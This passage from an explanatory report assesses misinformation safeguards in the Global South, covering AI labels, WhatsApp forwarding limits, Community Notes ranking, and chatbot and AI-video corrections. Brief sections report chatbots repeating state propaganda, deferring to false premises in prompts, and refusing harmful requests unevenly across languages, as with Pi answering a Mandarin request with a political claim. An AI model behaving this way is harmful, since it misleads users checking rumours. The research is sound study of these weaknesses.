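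Earlier figures for other kinds of false images are much higher. With help from journalists, Garimella and Eckles classified images from thousands of public political WhatsApp groups before the 2019 Indian election. About 13% were known misinformation, mostly pictures taken out of context, photoshopped images and memes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because public political groups attract more propaganda than most people's chats. But a perfect label for AI-generated images would have missed nearly all of the false images they found. In Uttar Pradesh, most of the labels would have appeared on harmless images such as greetings and devotional pictures, and people might have learned to ignore them.

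The 2024 figures are probably too low for today. AI tools have become better and easier to use, and recent counts on public platforms are much higher. AI Forensics found AI-made content in about a quarter of top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok in June 2025. In the 2026 EU audit, 11% of the posts found through sensitive keywords were deepfakes. These counts cover public posts in Europe that came up through search or recommendations, so they don't measure what share of images an Indian family receives. Another round of donations from the same districts would measure that share.

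### Why fact-checkers' figures are higher still

AI-made falsehoods now account for nearly a quarter of everything that the British organisation Full Fact checks, according to its article *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 of these items, which the article's author, O'Leary, says were seen tens of millions of times. The quarter and the 1.1% from Uttar Pradesh measure different things, so they don't show that AI fakery has increased more than twentyfold.

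Full Fact's figure is a share of the claims it chose to investigate. Fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading, might do harm and can be checked, so they don't count harmless AI-made greetings. Their choices also depend on what readers report and what staff find interesting. AI's share of their caseload would rise if they checked more deepfakes, even if people received no more of them than before.

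*A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020) found that 897 images fact-checkers had labelled false were shared 57,766 times in public Indian groups, or about 64 times each. Random images from the same groups were shared about four times each. Fact-checkers' caseloads therefore give a reasonable idea of which fakes reach many people, but not of the images people ordinarily receive.

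### The most that AI labels could achieve

Even with generous assumptions, AI labels can reduce average belief in falsehoods only a little. If AI made a fifth of the false posts people see, and platforms labelled a third of these, as they did with deepfakes in the EU audit, average belief in false posts would fall by about 0.02 SD. This assumes each label lowers belief by 0.27 SD, as "AI-generated" did in Germany. Labelling every AI-made post would increase the reduction to about 0.05 SD. Both estimates ignore any increase in belief in unlabelled posts.

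In some cases a label could matter much more than average, such as on a fake recording of a candidate on the eve of an election. A quick decision by someone who can contact the platform may then be more useful than labelling thousands of greetings. The assumption of one-fifth could also soon be too low. On a private messaging app, though, platforms may label almost nothing, in which case labels would have almost no benefit.

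### Forwarding limits and "forwarded" tags

A forwarding limit caps how many chats a user can send a message to at once. WhatsApp can enforce the limit without reading a message or deciding whether it is true, so the limit works with encryption and covers old photographs as well as deepfakes.

The effect of a forwarding limit grows with each round. Suppose one member of every group that receives the bridge video forwards it to as many groups as the app allows. With a limit of 20, the video reaches 20 groups in the first round, 400 in the second and 8,000 in the third. With a limit of five, it reaches 5, 25 and 125 groups in those rounds, and doesn't pass 8,000 until the sixth. The tighter limit slows the video without stopping it, which gives fact-checkers more time to respond.

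Few people forward everything to the maximum number of groups, and neither limit affects someone who would have chosen only two anyway. The limits mainly affect enthusiasts and organised campaigners, who also have the most reason to get round them. They can forward a message again to other groups, or save a video and send it as a new file. Indian parties are well placed to do this. They have created thousands of public groups, and more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to such a group, according to a 2018 survey cited in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021).

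The 57,766 shares of false images in India took place between July 2018 and June 2019, so at least some came after WhatsApp had limited forwarding there. The limit did not stop false images from spreading, but the figures can't show how much it reduced sharing, because it applied to everyone at once and left no comparison group. WhatsApp could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen regions different limits and counting forwards, without reading any messages.

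A forwarding limit also slows accurate messages, including flood warnings and fact-checks. The harm may be greater where people rely on WhatsApp for news and have few other sources. Fact-checkers can partly avoid the delay by sending their work directly to subscribers.

WhatsApp also labels messages that have passed through many chats as "forwarded many times". Readers can infer from the label that the relative who sent the message probably didn't create it, which might make them more cautious. The label could also make them more trusting, if they take popularity as a sign that other people found the message convincing. It doesn't indicate whether the message is accurate, and it disappears if someone saves a video and sends it as a new message.

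Researchers can at least use the "forwarded many times" tag to compare how far images have spread. Chauchard and Garimella did this and found that AI-made images were less likely than others to carry the tag. Most of the AI-made images were harmless, such as greetings, devotional images and art, so this finding may be a poor guide to how a convincing fake would spread.

Deactivation experiments test a more drastic measure. Researchers pay a random group of people to stop using an app, or some of its features, for several weeks and compare them with people who keep using it as usual. On WhatsApp, this removes accurate news and family conversations along with rumours, so people may believe fewer falsehoods but also know less about current events. The design can measure the app's overall effect on its users, but a regulator choosing between forwarding limits of five and 20 chats would need an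 experiment that varies the limit.

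## Crowd-written notes outside the United States

Crowd-written notes let users add corrections to particular posts, so a platform needn't hire fact-checkers in every country. Meta's version covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes PAO*. It does not cover private WhatsApp chats, where encryption hides the messages from the company. If someone downloads a video and forwards the file, the copy also lacks the note, just as it lacks a platform's AI label.

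### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers on X rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply count votes, since the larger side could then publish whatever suited it. It fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The overall mean is a starting point shared by all ratings.
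- The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is.
- The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note, whatever their viewpoint. X mainly uses this number to decide whether to show the note.
- The factors place every rater and every note on a line with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they are on opposite sides, it falls.

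The model places people close together on the line when they rate the same notes similarly. The line has no preset meaning, but in the United States it looks like the left-right political divide.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) rebuilt the model from 212.9 million public ratings in *Two Fault Lines*. They report that it also penalises large values, and penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. So when a note's popularity could be due to either its quality or its politics, the model attributes most of it to politics.

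Suppose a country has two parties, whose supporters have factors of +1 (party A) and −1 (party B). The overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the platform shows notes with an intercept of at least 0.35.

| Who finds the note helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of each party's supporters | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| All of party A's supporters and none of party B's | 0 | 0.50 | No |
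| All of party A's supporters; nobody from party B rates it | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

The third note fails despite unanimous support because, without ratings from party B, the model can't distinguish a good note from a partisan one. Ratings from people who usually disagree with party A would show which it is.

### Divides that don't fit on one line

Suppose that 10 of every 100 raters belong to a minority caste, five in each party. Someone writes a note that repeats a slur about that caste as if it were useful context, and all the raters except those 10 find it helpful. The average rating is 0.9 in both parties, so the note gets an intercept of 0.40, the same as the fair note in the table, and the platform shows it. If the 10 object to many such notes, the model may treat them as harsh raters.

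An evenly balanced divide causes the opposite problem. If northerners find a note helpful, southerners do not, and each party draws half its supporters from each region, the average rating is 0.5 and the intercept is 0. The platform therefore never shows the note, even if it is accurate. On any divide other than the main one, the system works much like a majority vote.

In India, people are divided by caste, religion, region and language at once, and which division the model detects depends on who volunteers and what they rate. In the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a technical expert suggests that the model could even detect a division over support for a soccer star. If one political camp supplies most of the raters, the model may detect a disagreement within that camp, and a note that both sides of it like will count as bridging a divide. The Board,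 which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, also heard from South Asian organisations that X's notes in India had favoured majorities. It considered the evidence limited but the risk plausible.

X's data suggest that one line is too few. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line cut the model's error by 6% on ratings not used to fit it, while a third line barely helped. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political division, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the hidden notes may simply have been worse notes. Still, division over trust could keep a note that cites a health ministry hidden wherever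 many people distrust the government.

There is also evidence that the single line means much the same thing in different countries. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that compared the line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it matched left and right. The study also found that X's notes did too little about polarising posts around elections, so identifying the line correctly doesn't guarantee that notes appear when they are most needed.

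### What random raters can do

Arechar and colleagues also used their 16-country experiment on prompts and tips to test whether ordinary people could replace fact-checkers. They averaged the accuracy ratings of 15 randomly chosen participants for each headline. In almost every country, these averages separated true headlines from false ones more than 90% of the time.

Averaging people's ratings works because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose people rate true headlines 4 out of 6 on average and false ones 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between people. One person's rating falls on the correct side of 3.5 only about 63% of the time, but the average of 15 people's ratings does so about 90% of the time. Mistakes that most people share do not cancel out, so averaging would help much less with a home remedy that nearly everyone wrongly trusts.

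This result is encouraging for crowd ratings in the Global South, but it doesn't show that Community Notes will work there. The researchers decided who rated which headline, whereas Community Notes volunteers choose what to rate and often have strong views about it. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the most active 10% of raters on X cast 61.5% of the ratings. The participants also judged short, clear-cut claims about COVID-19, while volunteers judge whether somebody else's note is helpful.

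A platform could match the experiment more closely by asking randomly chosen users to rate doubtful posts. That would reduce the influence of enthusiasts and provide ratings in languages with few volunteers. But it would not protect a minority from a prejudice that most of the raters share.

### Notes by language

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, counted the notes written on X between September 2024 and June 2025. The table compares English with six languages widely spoken in the Global South. X publishes the notes that end up rated "helpful".

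| Language | Contributors | Notes written | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 18,802 | 62,753 | 9.2% |
| Portuguese | 9,382 | 42,140 | 13.0% |
| Turkish | 3,819 | 14,621 | 16.5% |
| Arabic | 896 | 2,269 | 7.3% |
| Indonesian | 429 | 1,148 | 12.8% |
| Persian | 348 | 1,019 | 10.2% |

In the table, notes in the larger languages other than English are more likely to appear than notes in English, although several groups told the Oversight Board that non-English notes are far less likely to appear. This may be partly because X uses more lenient models in newer regions and smaller language communities. The Spanish and Portuguese figures also include notes from Spain and Portugal.

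The main problem is that people write few notes. India is among the countries that post most on X, yet Stewart and colleagues found only 391 notes in Hindi, 111 in Urdu, 96 in Tamil and 4 in Telugu. In languages with 100 to 999 notes, an average of 7.3% were rated helpful. At that rate, X would have shown about 29 Hindi notes in ten months. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none rated helpful. The shortage may be less severe than these numbers suggest, because India joined the programme only in April 2024 and English notes cover some Indian posts.

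By June 2026 there were more notes in Hindi, but still few. Andreou and Sirivianos counted 2,540 with at least five ratings, out of 2.3 million in all languages. X had published 8.4% of the Hindi notes, compared with 10.9% overall. Among notes with similar numbers of ratings, Hindi was the only one of the ten languages they checked in which X still published notes less often than average (9.3%), and they could not say why. X published Arabic notes much more often than average (18.4%). The researchers' software identified Hindi by its script, so it missed Hindi typed in Latin letters.

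These percentages also don't measure how much misinformation gets a note. Half the notes in a language could be published while nearly every false post stays uncorrected because nobody wrote a note on it.

Notes are also slow. The Oversight Board cites one study that found an average delay of 26 hours and another in which notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. By then, most of the people who will see a viral post have seen it, and many copies may already be on WhatsApp. Both averages combine all languages, and notes in languages with few raters probably take longer.

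Lowering the threshold for publishing notes in small languages would get them published sooner, but Andreou and Sirivianos advise against it because small pools of raters are the easiest for a coordinated group to take over. They suggest recruiting more raters in those languages and using machine translation so that speakers of other languages can rate the notes. Translation might work well for notes about a doctored photograph but less well for notes about a rumour that depends on local politics.

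### Notes written by AI

X already allows AI systems to write notes. The news site Indicator found that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*).

AI could write thousands of notes in Hindi or Hausa, but people would still have to rate them. If 300 volunteers each rate 10 notes a week, 100 notes get 30 ratings each. If AI raises the number of notes to 1,000, each gets only three ratings, and fewer notes may qualify to be shown. More notes would help only if the system directed raters to the most important ones, or if seeing more notes encouraged more people to rate.

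The Oversight Board worries that AI writers will make notes more alike and crowd out minority views, and that someone could tune a model to favour one side while appearing neutral. Meta told the Board it doesn't plan to let AI systems submit notes, although people may use AI to help write theirs.

### The Oversight Board's advice to Meta

Meta replaced professional fact-checking with notes in the United States in 2025 and then asked the Board which countries it should leave out of an expansion. The Board answered in March 2026:

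| Situation in a country | Advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave it out until Meta can show that contributors are safe from exposure |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave it out at first |
| Crisis or long-running conflict | Do not introduce notes |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave it out |
| Languages the system can't handle | Delay |
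| Election with serious risks that Meta's safeguards can't contain | Do not introduce notes before or during the vote |
| Violent divisions that don't fit on one line | Use extreme caution and start with countries more like those already tested |

The Board wants Meta to give more weight to the risk that notes cause harm than to the risk that they do too little good. It asked for a report every six months on the criteria Meta uses and how it applies them to each country.

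If applied strictly, this advice would keep notes out of much of the Global South, or delay them there, including in places with few professional fact-checkers. The Board accepts that notes could be useful in those places, and that dissidents might use them to challenge official claims if their identities were safe. But contributors whom the police can identify risk far more than those whose notes are never published. The weakest part of the advice is its evidence, which comes mostly from X because Meta shared only a few general figures, in confidence.

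Meta's response, updated in June 2026, lists the recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta says it intends to keep the Board informed and will consider the Board's criteria, possibly in a risk matrix. It has not promised to exclude any particular type of country.

### Meta's test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that users can sign up as contributors but the public will not see any notes during the test. Professional fact-checking continues for now, though Meta hopes notes will eventually replace it. The test excludes Brazil, and Meta has given no date for a full launch.

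The next day the Oversight Board (2026) said some of the 16 countries certainly have its listed risk factors, and that it had yet to receive Meta's first report on its criteria. It named no countries, but Nicaragua, whose government has driven many journalists into exile, is an obvious candidate. The Board also asked Meta to review the American results before expanding and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

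Meta says that its American programme has more than 1.4 million contributors, who have written over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July. Mündges takes the 50,000 to be published notes and compares them with the 49 million pieces of content that got a fact-checking label in the EU in 2025. Labels have a large advantage in this comparison because software copies each one to matching posts, while every copy of a post needs its own note. The gap is wider if the 50,000 includes unpublished notes. A year earlier, Meta had published only about 6% of the notes that people wrote. A fact-checking label can also reduce a post's reach on Facebook, but a note does not.

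LatamChequea (2026), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, argues that volunteers need professional fact-checks to cite, so ending Meta's programme would weaken the notes too. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since 14 organisations in the region take part in the programme. In Stewart and colleagues' data, 3.3% of Spanish notes on X linked to a certified fact-checker, and 10.8% of those were rated helpful, compared with 9.2% of all Spanish notes. This suggests losing fact-checkers would do only modest direct damage to Spanish notes, though losing the programme's labels would probably matter more.

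Meta could still use the hidden test to learn how long notes take to qualify in each country, what the division between raters represents, and whether speakers of Quechua or Guaraní take part. When the Board gave its advice, the system supported only six languages, and Spanish was the only one that most people in these countries speak. The test can't show whether notes change what people believe or share, because nobody outside the programme sees them. Mündges points out that Meta hasn't said what result would lead it to keep professional fact-checking. If Meta sets that standard after seeing the results, it could count almost any outcome as a success.

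## Chatbots and AI-made videos as correctors

Crowd-written notes appear only on public posts, but anyone can copy a WhatsApp message into a chatbot and ask whether it is true. The answer arrives in seconds, without the queue at a tipline. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 markets in which 10% of adults used an AI chatbot for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. A chatbot's correction helps only if it is accurate in the user's language and the user believes it.

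### Language gaps in 2025

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news for its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025). It counted an answer as a failure if it repeated the false claim or gave no information. The failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and 34% in French. Chinese, Spanish and French are all widely spoken in the Global South, and the chatbots did worse in Chinese and Spanish than in English but better in French. NewsGuard attributes the worst results to state media, which supply much of the online content in those languages.

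Chatbots' accuracy also depends on where a claim comes from. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet on 600 fact-checked statements from six regions. The models did better on statements from the Global North whether they had only the statement, could search Wikipedia, or had the official fact-check. The last result suggests that connecting a chatbot to a fact-checker's archive may not close this gap.

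Two larger tests from the same year had similar results. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested GPT-4o and four other models on 61,500 claims in 30 languages and found that they performed worse in underrepresented languages. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 organisations had already checked. Smaller models were less accurate but more confident, and the gaps were widest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South.

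### Have newer models closed the gap?

The leading commercial models have closed much of it, at least on medical questions. Smaller models, which people can run cheaply on their own computers, have not. The table draws on three tests from 2026:

- *HealMed* (2026) put medical exam questions and similar tasks to 14 models in nine languages, after medical experts had corrected the translations. The commercial models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.
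- *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa from one leading model and five that a clinic could run itself.
- Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, about Nigeria's population and health statistics in English and four Nigerian languages.

| Comparison | Leading commercial models | Other models |
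|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks: Thai, Swahili and Zulu against six larger languages | 1.9 to 5.5 points lower | up to 26.8 points lower |
| Medical answers: Hausa against English | no harmful answers in either language | harmful in 38% of cases, against 5% in English |
| Nigerian statistics: Yoruba against English | 4 to 10 points lower | 6 to 15 points lower |

The first row understates the gap for Zulu speakers because the models do much better in Thai. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 lower in Swahili and 28.9 lower in Zulu. In the Hausa test, one small model gave a substantial minority of its answers in Swahili, an unrelated language.

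Someone with a good internet connection can use a leading chatbot, sometimes for free. But a clinic or small newsroom that needs a cheap, private or offline tool may choose a small model. Qazi and colleagues note that organisations with few resources usually choose small models.

Part of the small models' problem may be easy to fix. Ahmad and colleagues gave eight open models the same 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every model scored higher in English than its average across the other languages. The smallest model, Llama-3B, scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic.

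The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the Llama model computes internally for each Arabic claim. The classifier scored 0.871, so the model contained information that its answers did not reflect. Shifting and rotating those numbers to line up with the ones for English claims raised the model's Arabic score to 0.841 without retraining. Across all eight models, the method closed 75% of the language gap. The test covered Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese, but no language of South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

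### Missing facts and poor searches

That method cannot help when the model lacks the fact. Afolabi and colleagues asked the same kinds of question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, such as what the fertility rate was in a given year. In English, the eight models averaged 49% to 50% on Britain and the United States and 20% on Nigeria. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language. GPT-5.6 scored 28% on Nigeria in English, 29% in Hausa and 31% in Igbo, so translating the question would have made little difference.

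The gap depends on the subject. In an English-language extension of the test to all 54 African countries, the best model scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture but 26% on statistics. A chatbot may therefore handle a rumour about who is president much better than a made-up vaccination rate. The models seem to have answered from memory, and web search might help.

Chatbots with web search can still be less accurate in some languages, though. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in February 2026, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and two versions of Gemini 3, on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day reporting by six BBC services. The chatbots answered 79.3% correctly in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's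 Headlines Through AI* (2026), even the five strongest systems got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages.

Poor searches caused over 70% of the errors. When the chatbots answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10%, based on an English industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%. Someone using the chatbot to check a Hindi message that quoted the BBC correctly might conclude that the message was false.

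The test itself may explain part of the Hindi gap. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. All the questions also came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English sources. But the BBC is easy to find online, so a rumour that only a district newspaper has covered would probably be harder to check.

Suzgun and colleagues also added small falsehoods to some of the English questions. The four chatbots they tested this way scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but 19% to 70% on these. People checking a rumour often ask this kind of question, such as "Why did the minister resign?" when the minister is still in office.

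Hints of this kind might mislead models more often in some languages than in others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to a source. Claude did so 3.8% of the time in English, 5.1% in Hindi and 20% to 24% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. GPT did so less often in Hindi and Telugu than in English. The questions differed between languages, so these figures can't show that language was the cause.

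A search can also turn up propaganda. In July 2026, Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false claims favourable to China (*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, 2026). The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, though three of them, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. Figures for individual chatbots are imprecise because each gave only 20 answers per language to ordinary users' questions. Meta's rise from 10% to 25%, for example, is a change from two answers to five. We can't measure progress by comparing these rates with the 2025 ones, because the claims were different and the earlier audit also counted non-answers as failures.

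### Requests to write false content

Companies also train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as writing a fake news story. There is little published evidence on whether these refusals hold in every language. In one example from Lin and Blachez, Inflection's chatbot, Pi, refused in English to write a post containing a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister. Asked in Mandarin, it did not write the post either, but replied that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

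*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers harmful requests in general rather than misinformation. Larger and commercial models refused more often than small ones in all seven languages tested. Some of the small models' answers were harmless only because they were badly written. Of the small models' Igbo and Swahili answers that the researchers audited, 35% were garbled or barely fluent and another 9% misunderstood the request. This protection will disappear as small models get better at writing Igbo, unless developers also improve their refusals.

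### A chatbot for miscaptioned photographs

Even an accurate chatbot might not change what people believe. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested this with online survey panels in the United States, India and Singapore between October 2024 and February 2025. They used real photographs with false captions, including one of trains in Singapore with a caption crediting the BJP for bringing the metro to Indian cities.

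They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The control group saw unrelated news.
- The links group saw links to sources, without any explanation.
- The static group read a written fact-check.
- The chatbot group went through a scripted conversation, run on the open model Llama 3.1. It asked them to compare the picture with the caption, check the source and weigh the evidence, and then gave a verdict.

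The chatbot improved discernment by 0.097 SD, while neither the links nor the written fact-check had a detectable effect on it. All three reduced people's willingness to share the false posts by 0.11 to 0.12 SD. When people were tested again without help about a week later, no group still did better than the control group.

Discernment here means the average correctness of a person's ratings across all the posts they saw, which is not the usual definition. The paper describes the six posts as misinformation in one place and as a mix of true and false in another. If most were false, people who doubted everything would have scored well. The researchers also did not count willingness to share true posts, so people may have become more reluctant to share anything.

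The abstract gives a sample of about 2,200, but this counts only the chatbot group (1,099 people) and the control group (1,104). The researchers assigned 4,282 people to the four groups in all. The India figures are inconsistent, because the paper lists 781 Indians as assigned to the chatbot and control groups but includes 889 in its analysis of those groups.

### Did the effect fade faster in India?

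The table shows how the chatbot group differed from the control group, in points on five-point scales.

| | United States | India | Singapore | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment, straight after | +0.055 | +0.054 | +0.069 | +0.062 |
| Willingness to share false posts, straight after | −0.127 | −0.173 | −0.173 | −0.158 |
| Change in discernment over the next week | −0.007 | −0.163 | −0.145 | −0.100 |

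The evidence is too weak to say that chatbot corrections fade faster in India. The measured decline was much steeper there than in the United States, but the difference of 0.156 points has a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way. Jaidka and colleagues also tested whether the effects over the week differed between countries and found no sign that they did (p = 0.77). The study was so small that it could detect only large differences, so this result doesn't show that the countries are the same.

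The researchers suggest the chatbot may have left Indians worse off than no correction at all, but this is also unclear. If the initial gain of 0.054 had simply disappeared, the table would show a change of −0.054. The measured change of −0.163 is larger, but its margin of error is about 0.18, so the gain could have faded without the chatbot doing any harm.

The paper's strongest evidence for a real Indian decline is a second analysis that found a fall of 0.528 points (p = 0.0008). But this analysis compares the later score with each person's rating of only the last false post they saw in the first session. The chatbot had probably just corrected that post, so some fall from such a high point is unsurprising. Scores in the links and static groups also fell by about 0.25 points on this measure, though not significantly.

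A week later, all three treated groups in the United States outperformed the control group by 0.45 to 0.58 points on posts they had already seen, but not on new ones. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to repetition, but repetition should have helped the control group too, so the treated participants may instead have remembered the corrections. Only a minority of participants saw a repeated post, and in Singapore the chatbot group did worse on repeated posts.

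### A familiar face on an AI-made video

*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* reports an experiment that reached people whom online panels miss. The researchers worked with a literacy centre for women in Mangolpuri, a poor part of Delhi. Interviewers screened 800 women, selected those who believed at least one false health claim, and followed 434 of them to the end of the study.

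The researchers first asked local doctors, pharmacists and health workers which false beliefs they met most often. They chose ten, such as that vaccines cause infertility or that childlessness is a curse, and used AI to write a script about them, which two health professionals reviewed. A video generator then produced two versions of a 12-minute video with the same Hindi script. The presenter looked like a local health worker and called herself Ganga Devi in one version, and looked Western and called herself Amy in the other.

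Before the video and again afterwards, interviewers read each woman questions about five of the claims. Scores run from −1 (full belief in the false claims) to +1 (full rejection).

| | Ganga Devi | Amy | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 188 | 162 | 84 |
| Score before the video | +0.203 | +0.135 | +0.039 |
| Score straight after | +0.324 | +0.199 | not asked again |
| Gain straight after | +0.121 | +0.064 | |
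| Gain three weeks later | +0.139 | +0.072 | |

The gains lasted for three weeks in both groups, and the gain from the local presenter was about twice as large. The abstract's claim that she reduced misinformation belief by 30% is overstated. It compares her group's score after the video with the score of the women who saw none, but her group was already 0.164 points ahead before the video, which accounts for more than half of the difference.

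The local presenter's lead over the Western one also varied over time. Adjusted for the women's starting scores, it was 0.099 points straight after the video, had disappeared two weeks later, and was 0.129 points after three weeks. Individual women's answers varied a lot between sessions, so some of the change in the lead is probably noise.

After the video, interviewers also asked the women five new questions about false beliefs it had covered, in words they had not heard before. The local presenter had no significant advantage over the Western one. Neither presenter's group improved more than expected from the no-video group's answers, since the new questions were easier for everyone.

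The clear gains were on questions the women had already answered once. The first round may have made them listen for the answers, or they may have guessed which answer the interviewer wanted when they heard the same question again straight after a video on the subject. Asking the no-video group twice could have separated these two explanations.

Three weeks later, the local presenter's advantage was 0.192 points on beliefs that families and neighbours enforce, such as that infertility is always the woman's fault, and 0.041 on gaps in medical knowledge, such as what vaccines do. The researchers suggest that a woman who gives up a belief her mother-in-law holds needs someone of similar standing on her side. The interviews give some support for this, since eleven women referred to the local presenter by name or by a family-style title, while nobody called the other presenter by her name, Amy.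 The idea is worth testing again because it would help health ministries decide which videos need a local presenter.

Both presenters began by saying they were artificial health assistants, yet about half the women thought the one they saw was a real person. A spoken notice would suit people who read little, but one sentence at the start evidently doesn't explain enough.

### Why the two results differ

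Jaidka and colleagues tested whether people could judge photographs better on their own a week later, which takes skill, while the Delhi researchers tested whether women still rejected the specific claims the video had explained. People can remember that vaccines don't cause infertility without getting better at judging new rumours.

Other research on AI dialogues fits this explanation. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people discuss news items with a chatbot over a month. Participants were 21% more accurate with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The researchers contrast this with the earlier American experiment on conspiracy theories, in which a conversation durably reduced belief in the theory discussed. The classes in Bihar did build a lasting skill, but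 they lasted 14 weeks and required a teacher.

The medium may also matter. The chatbot's users had to read and type through several steps. In the sample conversation with an Indian participant, which is in English, he gave short, vague replies such as "Yeah right", and the chatbot moved on to its next question. The women in Delhi only had to watch and listen, usually in a group, and an interviewer asked the questions in person.

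The participants differed too. About 65% of the Indian panel was under 35, and everyone in it was comfortable enough online to take surveys, while many of the women in Delhi could not use a phone without help. The experiments also covered different topics, one largely political photographs and the other beliefs about women's bodies. The two results therefore can't show that video works better than chat. A study comparing them would need to give both treatments to both kinds of people, on the same claims.

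After these experiments, we still don't know how well a more fluent chatbot that speaks Hindi would work, or what happens when people ask about rumours they have come across themselves. We also don't know whether women would watch a 12-minute health video at home without an interviewer or a payment of 500 rupees, or whether their new beliefs would lead them to visit a clinic.

Neither experiment tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Health professionals had reviewed the video's script, and the chatbot seems to have had the photographs' original captions. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rumour in Hausa or Zulu gets an answer without either safeguard, and may not be able to tell whether it is right. In languages where the available models are weak, reviewed recordings are probably the safer choice for now, because a health worker can check a script before thousands of people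 watch the video, while nobody can check every chatbot reply.

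## How to test whether a safeguard transfers

In India, Facebook's literacy tips helped a highly educated online panel but had no detectable effect on villagers whom interviewers visited at home. Other Indian trials recruited English-speaking students, YouTube viewers and women at a literacy centre in Delhi. A claim that a safeguard worked in India could refer to any of these groups, and a planner in Patna should draw a different lesson from each.

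Anyone who claims that a safeguard transfers has to specify which people, which version of the safeguard, which outcome and which setting they mean, and whether the effect is the same size or only in the same direction. A ministry weighing costs needs to know the size, while a researcher testing a theory may need only the direction, which is easier to establish.

### Reweighting a result for a different population

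Pearl and Bareinboim describe the usual method for carrying over the size of an effect. In Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), *External Validity*, the example is a trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect at every age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the researchers keep the effect for each age group and average the effects again using New York's mix of ages:

effect in the target population = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

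Suppose a literacy lesson improves discernment by 0.10 SD among people with high digital literacy and by 0.01 SD among everyone else. In an online panel where 80% of people have high digital literacy, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.082 SD. In a district where 30% do, the average effect is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037 SD, less than half as large, even though each group responds the same way in both places.

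The trial has to include enough people from every group for reweighting to work. If only 20 people in a panel of 2,000 never finished primary school, reweighting could make those 20 represent most of a district, and anything unusual about them could then skew the estimate. Reweighting can't be used if a group is missing entirely, and online panels usually leave out people who can't read.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

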